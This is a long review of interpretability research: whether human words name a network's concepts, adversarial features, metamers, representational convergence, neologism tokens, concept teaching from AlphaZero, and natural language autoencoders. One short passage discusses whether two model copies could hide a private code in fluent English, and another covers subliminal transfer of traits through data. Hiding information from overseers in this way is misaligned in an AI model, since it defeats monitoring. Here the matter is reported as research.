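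Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on predictive patterns that have no human name, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their experiment shows that such patterns exist in ordinary photographs, and that networks can learn them even when visible patterns are available. It doesn't measure how much of a normal network's behaviour depends on them, and human names might still describe the rest of that behaviour well.

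It also matters that these patterns have no obvious name. Freiesleben recalls a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Labelling its evidence "wolf" would have been wrong, but a more careful researcher could have found the correct label, the ordinary word "snow".

### Signal, noise or artifact

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to the question of whether a pattern that predicts the right answer, but that no person can see, is a real property of dogs. Goodman's puzzle uses the word "grue", which means green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which make different predictions about emeralds after t. Goodman concluded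 that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, since ancestors who noticed useful properties survived.

Quine's reply gives people some reason to trust their own categories, but no reason to think that other categories would fail. A network did not evolve, and might make good predictions using different categories. Buckner compares this to birds with an extra type of colour receptor, which can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us because we lack that receptor.

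Good predictions don't settle the matter, though, because a pattern can be an artifact, which is neither signal nor noise. A lens flare in a photograph helps predict where the light was, but it isn't an object in the scene, and its shape depends on the camera. Similarly, Buckner used to get a visual migraine whenever he cycled through a particular German forest in flickering sunlight. The jagged pattern he saw reliably predicted the forest but wasn't a feature of it.

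Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether an unfamiliar feature is an artifact, like a lens flare in a photograph: work out which choices in a network's design produce it, check whether very different learning methods also find it, and check whether intervening on it changes anything in the world. These tests help a scientist decide whether to trust the feature, but a critic of human labels doesn't need to settle that question. If a network relies on the feature, then it is part of the correct explanation of what the network does even if it is an artifact, and calling it "dog" is a mistake either way.

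### What researchers have found since

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran something close to Buckner's second test. They built datasets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a normally labelled collection of pictures. They then trained networks on each dataset in four ways, one with labels and three without, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the worst result for the robust features was 79.1% of what the same method achieves on the original pictures, and the worst for the non-robust features was 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

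That makes them look more like artifacts than like the extra colours a bird sees. But the features came from networks trained with labels, which gives that kind of training an advantage. The argument also fails to answer the critic, because networks trained with labels still use the shortcuts.

Another reply is that the strange features are familiar ones that people fail to recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than the noise-like changes suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a mechanism. If a network stores more features than it has units, their directions overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them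 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to "cat", although no single change is large. The result looks like noise to a person, but every feature involved might have a good human name.

Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with 20 units, more overlap between features made the network easier to attack, and training it to resist attacks reduced the overlap. They could test only the second finding in a real image network, and only indirectly. They propose that training on mislabelled pictures works because the changes to those pictures encode combinations of "genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, the mislabelled-picture result gives much less support to the third premise.

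In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original result and narrowed its scope. They checked whether each altered picture also changes the output of four other networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. If it does, the change has probably touched a pattern in the data; otherwise it has probably hit a blind spot of one network. They then rotated, cropped or recoloured the pictures. Ordinary attacks still fooled the network 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of the pictures from attacks built not to transfer to other networks went back to their correct label. Weak attacks often exploit blind spots, while stronger ones mostly exploit patterns in the data, so an adversarial example alone is not evidence of an alien category.

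Metamers give more direct evidence about grouping. A metamer for a network is an input that produces the same activations as another input at some stage, and therefore at every later stage. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations matched those of a natural picture. They then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. People could recognise the object in metamers matched at early stages, but did little better than chance on those matched at the latest stages, in all ten vision networks of the first experiments. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise. Recordings of speech gave the same pattern. Changes to the networks' training or design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people never recognised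 them as well as the networks did.

A late stage of such a network groups a photograph of a dog with pictures (its metamers) that nobody would call a dog. The label "dog" is therefore wrong for that stage if it has to cover every possible picture. But it may still be right for ordinary photographs, since nobody sees these metamers outside a laboratory. Other networks also tend not to recognise the metamers that people don't recognise, so these groupings seem to be quirks of individual networks, whereas the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are supposed to be common to many.

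Language models may have an equivalent. In subliminal learning, a model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. A human reader would see no connection between the numbers and cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of extra training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. If so, the effect is weaker evidence of how models normally represent numbers or cats.

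### Predicting from the name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim picture human concepts and machine concepts as overlapping sets, with some concepts belonging only to people and some only to machines. They expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection. They also think researchers are biased towards finding human-like things in networks, and that familiar names strengthen this bias.

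Hewitt and colleagues use the example of the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it did reasonably well on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. Hewitt and colleagues don't think the label is bad as a first approximation, but they think OpenAI found a machine concept that only partly overlaps with the human concept of sentiment, and that the differences are systematic and unexplored. Another person's idea of sentiment also differs from mine, but probably in ways I could guess.

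Calling this a sentiment neuron could mislead a company that uses it to find angry letters from customers. Anger is a negative sentiment, so the company might expect the neuron to work, but the evidence comes from film reviews, and a polite letter threatening legal action has little in common with a bad review. With a label like "tracks praise and criticism in film reviews", the company would probably have tested the neuron on letters first.

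Hewitt and colleagues argue for this premise but do not test it. Ramaswamy and colleagues came closer to testing it when they asked 125 people to guess which of four classes a network had chosen for a picture. Some saw explanations made of named concepts, and others saw ten example pictures for each class. People were right 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 60.0% with the examples, a small difference given how much individuals varied. But the study included only pictures for which the correct concepts lead to the network's actual answer, so the errors came from people failing to spot the concepts. With 32 concepts, for example, they noticed only 56.8% of those present. The study left out cases where the name itself would mislead, which are the cases the premise is about.

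The better evidence is indirect. Anyone who relied on the neuron descriptions that Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested would often have been wrong. It is still unknown how often people rely on names without checking them.

### Counting concepts

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, but the number of things depends on who is counting. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, so a Russian speaker could say that a unit that responds to both has two meanings, while an English speaker would count one. In the example with three animals, the unit for "dog or sheep" had two meanings until somebody grouped them under one, "four-legged".

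One way to avoid imposing human categories is to define a feature by how a network would represent it. A forum question, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, cites a definition from researchers at Anthropic, in which a feature is something that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This definition doesn't depend on a human observer, but it is hard to apply because nobody can train the larger network just to check.

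Ait Hou and Hwa studied a case in which two reasonable ways of counting disagree. If a neuron responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers, it has two meanings if we count senses and one if we count words. They compared how much neuron activity overlaps between pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
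| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They used 407 words with several senses and nine language models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, a shared word with different meanings produced more overlap than a shared meaning with different words. For the largest, Meta's Llama 2 70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. They express the gap as a share of the full range:

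R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same).

For that model, R is 0.45, so the extra overlap from sharing a word is almost half the difference between the most and least similar kinds of pair.

Some of this is unsurprising, since a word enters the model as the same list of numbers whatever it means, and the model needs a few layers to compute the sense from the context. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is not merely inherited from the input, and they say the test is whether R is higher in the MLP neurons than in the input embeddings. But they report an R of 0.71 to 0.88 for the embeddings, while in GPT-2 the neurons start at 0.74 and fall to 0.29 in later layers. This looks more like an inherited signal that fades as the model computes the meaning.

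Shared words explain some of the apparent polysemanticity of neurons. Among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activate neurons flagged as polysemantic by a standard measure share a word form. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label, though they consider this a conservative estimate. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, with between 18% and 36% of their active features responding about equally to both senses of a word.

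Ablation can help show which count matters to the network. In GPT-2, removing neurons that respond more strongly to one sense of a word made the model worse at sentences with that sense and barely affected sentences with the other. Removing neurons that don't distinguish the senses had little effect on either. So the network does use the distinction between senses, in less than 1% of its neurons. But people had already defined the senses being tested, which come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Ait Hou and Hwa used only pairs of senses that are far apart in WordNet, and changing the minimum distance didn't change the order of the four conditions. The experiment would not detect a network that divided "bank" in some other way.

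### Whether networks converge on human categories

Perhaps the mismatch will shrink, because networks learn from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, and human categories might be the natural way to organise this material. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are becoming more alike as they grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If human categories also reflect reality, large networks should end up with something close to them.

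Their main measure uses a set of pictures with captions. For each pair, they find the k pictures that a vision network places closest to the picture and the k captions that a language model places closest to the caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that come from the same picture-caption pairs, averaged over the whole set. This is relevant to the question about names because captions are in human words. If a vision network groups pictures the way a language model groups their captions, that is some evidence that it uses categories people would recognise.

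*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the score depends heavily on how many pictures there are to choose from. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, where chance is about 0.01, a vision network and a language model scored 0.135, so they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. In a small set, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a large set, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the number of pairs, agreement stayed stable as that number grew. Image and text networks seem to group things into the same broad kinds but arrange the things within each kind differently. Neither stronger language models nor richer captions removed that difference.

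Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. For networks with 24 and 32 layers, that is 768 comparisons, and chance will inflate the highest score. Some measures also rise with the number of units in a layer. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the procedure and used the results as a baseline. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between items no longer matched. Koepke and colleagues add that comparing ten neighbours out of about 1,000 is still coarse, so the remaining similarity may again reflect only broad kinds.

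The debate is still open. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence for convergence in networks that learn to predict how a scene will change, though the extent of convergence depends on their design. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) measures relations between items separately from the distances between them, both at small and large scales. On present evidence, a broad label such as "car" is better supported than a narrow one such as "hatchback seen from the left".

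Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that a human label is correct. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A state that responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights may represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it may represent "horse or cow on a dark night". Two networks that both respond this way agree completely, but the label "horse" could be wrong for both. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks are aligned with one another but says there is no reason to add that they are approaching a deeper truth.

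Hewitt and colleagues expect the conceptual gap between people and machines to widen as machines surpass us. Their example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert Go players and may have rested on a concept that no person had. The move could instead have come from familiar concepts and a much deeper search, so better performance doesn't prove that a network has new categories. But it does remove one reason to expect human categories, because a network that has to beat human answers may not benefit from copying human distinctions, as one that only has to match them might.

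### The same complaint about brains

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument. In *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019), György Buzsáki complains that the field inherited its vocabulary from philosophers and psychologists who knew little about the brain. Researchers started with words like "attention", "memory" and "emotion", then looked for the cells or regions responsible for each. But the brain may not be divided into those categories. Buzsáki would rather start with the brain's own patterns of activity and ask how they acquire meaning through the animal's actions.

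Probes have the same weakness, because the researcher chooses the word first. But Buzsáki's complaint is mainly about names for mental processes. "Dog" names something in the input, and anyone can check it against more pictures. A name for a process, such as "planning", is harder to check, because people disagree about which cases count. Such names are also easier to justify for networks trained on human text than for brains. The training text uses these words millions of times, and tracking how people use "attention" helps a network predict the next word.

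### Names as hypotheses

A defender of labels can accept much of this and still use "horse" as a guess about neuron 239. If the guess is right, the neuron should respond to horses in other datasets too. If it doesn't, the researcher can drop or narrow the label. Scientists in other fields also start with borrowed words, and this does no lasting harm if they are willing to give them up.

The critic can answer that researchers test a label only against alternatives they can think of, which are also in human words. Comparing "horse" with "pool table" won't reveal a category for which there is no word. But a researcher can discover that a label is wrong without naming the right category. Feather and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search for pictures that a network treats like a given photograph, and only afterwards asked people what they saw. Researchers could search in the same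 way for pictures that strongly activate a neuron labelled "horse" but contain no horse. People would still have to judge what is in the pictures, but the search would not be limited to categories they can name.

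## Naming concepts that people do not already have

Some researchers have tried to describe networks without relying on existing words. They have coined new words, taught a network's concepts to people through examples, and trained language models to describe activations in free text. Human categories can still influence the results of each method in other ways, such as through the choice of training examples.

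### New words

Hewitt and colleagues, who argued against using existing vocabulary, propose neologisms, or new words. People who read "sentiment neuron" may think they already know what the neuron does, but when they read an invented word, they can tell that they have to find out. A short word is also easier to combine with other words than a long description is, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word succeeds only if it applies often enough to be useful and learners can grasp its meaning.

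The new words are extra tokens in a language model's vocabulary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, develop the method and add a way to ask the model what a new word means:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary. Its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it at the input, starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word.
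2. Collect questions, each with one response that shows the concept and one ordinary response that doesn't. Add "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new token in the gap.
3. Adjust the embedding until the model gives more probability to responses that show the concept. Freeze everything else in the model.
4. Ask the model for synonyms or a description of the token.
5. Put the description in the prompt in place of the token, and measure whether the model behaves in the same way. This step is called plug-in evaluation.

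Since step 3 changes only the new embedding, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new token.

The researchers tried seven simple concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with 700 questions for training and 100 for testing. They report how much of the gap between ordinary responses and training responses a word or description closes:

share closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score).

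For example, Gemma's ordinary answers average 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" average 1.2. Gemma gave "statement" as one synonym for that token, and asking for "a statement answer" lowered the average to 7.0 sentences. That closes (42.9 − 7.0) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 86% of the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
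| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words also worked for five concepts, such as "references to islands and geographical locations", from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. For four of the five, the new word did about as well as an instruction that spells out the concept.

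To get the long descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each token, and a stronger model condensed the answers into one instruction. On average these instructions work nearly as well as the tokens, but a high score doesn't show that an instruction means the same thing as the token. For example, the training responses for "wrong answers" were incorrect or fatally flawed answers to the question, but the description includes an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters. Both the token and the description produce wrong answers, and the test measures only how wrong they are.

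### Machine-only synonyms

Some of the synonyms affect the model but look wrong to people. When asked for ten synonyms of the single-sentence token, Gemma described it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in its list. The etymology is made up, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained with the token, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google, so other companies' models might respond differently. The researchers also relied on their own judgment that people would see no connection, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out.

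Some of the odd synonyms may be left over from the word each embedding started as. The token for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" already closes 27% of the gap. The token for wrong answers started as "single", and its synonyms were words like "small", "tiny" and "mini". However, asking for "a record answer" left the number of sentences unchanged, so the effects don't come from adding just any word. Training the same concept from several unrelated starting words would help separate what the model learned from what the starting word contributed.

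### Whose concept the word names

The researchers chose all seven concepts in the table themselves and had a language model write the examples. People already had concepts such as flattery before Gemma had tokens for them, so this experiment teaches human concepts to a model. To name one of the network's own concepts, researchers would have to base the examples on a distinction that the network makes.

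In a small experiment of this kind in the original proposal, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a token for a new word on the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". Gemma refused one "extremely not" request, for a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest, so the new word revealed something about Gemma's standard, although the difference in scores is modest.

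The later study has a token for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer is. No everyday word describes that property. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. This part of the study measured only how well the token controlled Gemma's answers, so we can't conclude from it whether Gemma could have explained the token.

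Also, a neologism of this kind is an added input that causes a behaviour, rather than a label for a unit or direction already in the network. Many different internal processes could lead from that input to, say, a short answer.

### Teaching a network's concepts to chess players

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the network's activations and used no words at all. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, and it plays far better than any person. Before each move it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v, using few units, that satisfies

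v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ at every move t,

where h⁺ₜ and h⁻ₜ are a layer's activations along the chosen and the rejected continuation. Each such direction is a candidate concept, and the positions that satisfy its inequalities serve as examples of it.

They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test for novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild the concept's direction more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

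Both sets of activations in the novelty test come from AlphaZero, so the test shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. It does not show that people lack the concept, because a grandmaster could understand an idea but rarely get to play it.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

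| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If eight rises and two falls add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts is at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

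Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that the later puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to randomly chosen positions could have tested the second possibility. The researchers ran that control on the weaker versions of AlphaZero, but not on people. The weaker versions learned more from a concept's examples than from random ones.

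In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's position, and then retreated it to e3. Later in the line White gives up the queen, which is sound only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with another example of the same concept. They say that the plans improve the placement of pieces and exploit weaknesses, which is also true of much good chess.

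The method avoids forcing a concept into existing words, but it leaves people unsure what they have learned. A player might have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a simpler human idea that happens to give the same move in two of the four test positions.

There is some other evidence that people could learn unfamiliar concepts from strong chess networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers might just discard information that the network no longer needs for choosing a move.

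### Descriptions in free text

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of directions, which somebody then has to name. A natural language autoencoder uses written text in place of the directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models, each time from two adapted copies of the model under study:

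1. The verbalizer receives the activations h at one token, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its own estimate ĥ of the activations.
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

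where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if it is always exactly right. The Claude versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even to be in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, and train the verbalizer to imitate its summaries before the main training begins. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from that style. Because this training keeps the output in human language, its readability is not evidence that the network's own categories are human ones.

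Two copies of a model could still hide a private code in fluent English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Many individual claims are still false, and training didn't reduce the rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the topic helped more than unrelated false claims. This fits the argument in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong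 about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness by checking whether each claim is true of the activation.

Editing a description tests functional role more directly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the model's choice between odd and even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence about the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations affect the choice, but say the activations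 could equally represent the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) show in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, to guess facts such as an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Better reconstruction doesn't always mean more useful text, however. After the first stretch of training, descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made the text vague.

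All these tests look for things that already have names, like a native language or a historical period, so they can't show what happens to a concept that has no name. Like other models that write labels, the verbalizer has to produce a description even if no words fit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information may be "unverbalizable". The 20–40% of variance that their reconstructions miss could include concepts without names, or it could be detail that would take too many words to describe.

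### What the reader has to learn

A label made of familiar words is useful immediately, even if it is partly wrong. A new word can match the network's concept as closely as its training examples allow, but readers must work to learn it before it is useful. After studying a handful of solved positions for each AlphaZero concept, world champions still got more than half of the new positions wrong, and most people who need to understand a network know less about its subject than those players know about chess.

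A rough description in existing words can help a learner get started, as long as nobody mistakes it for a definition. The learner then has to predict what the network will do in cases they haven't seen. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters this way, while the two neologism studies measured only how the new words affect the model.

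## Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind recognises a word or a face with one dedicated unit or with a pattern across many. A researcher could explain a network of dedicated units one unit at a time, but if the network uses patterns, even a perfect list of what each unit responds to might not explain how the network tells one thing from another.

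### Three codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the definitions that most of the later debate uses. In a localist code, each item has its own unit, whereas in a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps to represent many items.

A sparse code is a distributed code in which only a few units are active for any one item. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) measures sparseness by *a*, the share of items that a unit responds to. With *U* items, *a* is 1/*U* for a localist unit and 1/2 in a fully distributed code. If a network has 1,000 units and uses 20 of them for each of 10,000 items, each unit responds to an average of 200 items, so the average *a* is 2%.

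Those 200 items may or may not have anything in common. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, treat this as a separate question from sparseness. A sparse code can still have polysemantic neurons. For example, a neuron in a rodent's hippocampus may fire at only one spot in a room, but at an unrelated spot in a very similar room.

Whether a code is localist depends on which items we ask about. Plaut and McClelland's example is a 1981 model of reading that has units for strokes, for letters in each position and for whole words. The unit for "t" at the start of a word is localist with respect to letters. But "time" activates four letter units, each of which is also active for many other words, so the letter units are a distributed code for words. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, instead calls a unit localist if its activity means something regardless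 of the activity of other units, which makes the letter units localist without qualification. Roy's test is closer to what someone interpreting a network needs, because anyone who can read the letter units can work out the word.

### A unit for DOG that also responds to LOG

Suppose a unit in a word-reading network has an activation of 0.9 for DOG, 0.4 for LOG and FOG, and 0 for every other word. The unit looks distributed if we count all three words that activate it, but localist if we count only activations above 0.5, because only DOG passes that threshold.

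The right answer depends on how the rest of the network uses the 0.4, which recordings from the DOG unit alone can't show. In one possible network, LOG has its own unit, later layers respond only to word units above 0.5, and the 0.4 is a side effect of the letters LOG shares with DOG. Removing the DOG unit would stop this network from identifying DOG but wouldn't affect other words. In another, no unit is strongly active for LOG, and later layers identify it by adding the 0.4 to similar amounts from several other units. Removing the DOG unit would make this network worse at identifying LOG and FOG as well.

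Redundancy complicates this test. Plaut and McClelland note that most localist theories give each item several copies of its unit. If ten units respond only to DOG, each has a clear meaning, but removing one may have no effect.

### Capacity

Suppose a layer has n units, each either on or off, and represents one item at a time. The number of items it can represent depends on the code:

| Code | Number of patterns | 20 units | 100 units |
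|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per item | n | 20 | 100 |
| Exactly k active units (here k = 5) | C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) | 15,504 | 75,287,520 |
| Any pattern | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |

A network can't safely use all of these patterns. Many of them differ by a single unit, so one faulty unit can turn one item's pattern into another's.

The table also omits an advantage of the localist code, which is that it can show several items at once. Twenty on-off units have 1,048,576 possible states under any code. If an unrestricted code uses each state for a different item, it can show only one item at a time. A localist code uses the same states for combinations of its 20 items, so it can show DOG and CAT together without confusion.

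If only a few items are ever present at once, a localist code wastes capacity. Hinton and colleagues measure this with the information that a unit carries on average, in bits, if it is on with probability p:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A unit that is on half the time carries 1 bit, and a unit that is on 1% of the time carries about 0.08.

Hinton and colleagues also show that units with broad responses can give a more precise code than units with narrow ones. Suppose n units record the position of a point in a space with k dimensions, and each unit is active when the point is within a distance r of that unit's centre. As the point moves along a line, the pattern changes whenever it enters or leaves a unit's zone. The number of positions that the code can distinguish along the line is therefore proportional to

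n · rᵏ⁻¹.

In six dimensions, doubling r makes the code 32 times as accurate with the same number of units. The units together locate a point more precisely, even though each one locates it less precisely. A researcher who examined these units one at a time would therefore badly underestimate what the network represents. This scheme, called coarse coding, fails when many points are close together, and it suits only tasks in which nearby points need similar treatment.

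### Generalisation and damage

Distributed codes also generalise without a separate mechanism for doing so. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. It does this by strengthening the connections from every unit that is active for chimpanzees. Suppose four units are active for chimpanzees, three of those are also active for gorillas, and learning adds 0.25 to each connection towards "likes onions". Support for the claim rises by 1 for chimpanzees and by 0.75 for gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, it weakens the connections from the units that all apes share. Support for the claim about chimpanzees then comes mostly from the units that distinguish them from other apes.

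A localist network needs an additional process, such as letting each active unit partly activate the units for similar things. Hinton and colleagues admit that such a network is hard to distinguish clearly from a distributed one.

Overlap between a network's internal patterns is harmful when similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as with words that look alike but have different meanings. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) explain that the network may then do better to keep these patterns far apart, and that a localist code is the most efficient way to do that.

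Hinton and colleagues tested whether a distributed code could link words to arbitrary meanings. Their network, which had 20 units in its middle layer, learned randomly chosen meanings for 20 three-letter words with 99.9% accuracy. Removing one middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, rather than the complete loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word.

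In another test, Hinton and colleagues added noise to the network's connections, which reduced its accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained it on most of the words. The network also improved on the words they had left out. They regard this recovery as a sign of a distributed code, because retraining on some words would not repair the others if each word had a separate unit.

Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, argue that localist codes can resist damage too. If a random 20% of units fail, a distributed code loses about 20% of its information every time. An item coded by a single unit has an 80% chance of being unharmed and a 20% chance of being lost completely. The average loss is the same, and copies of the unit make a complete loss less likely. With three copies, the chance that all of them fail is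 0.2³, or 0.8%.

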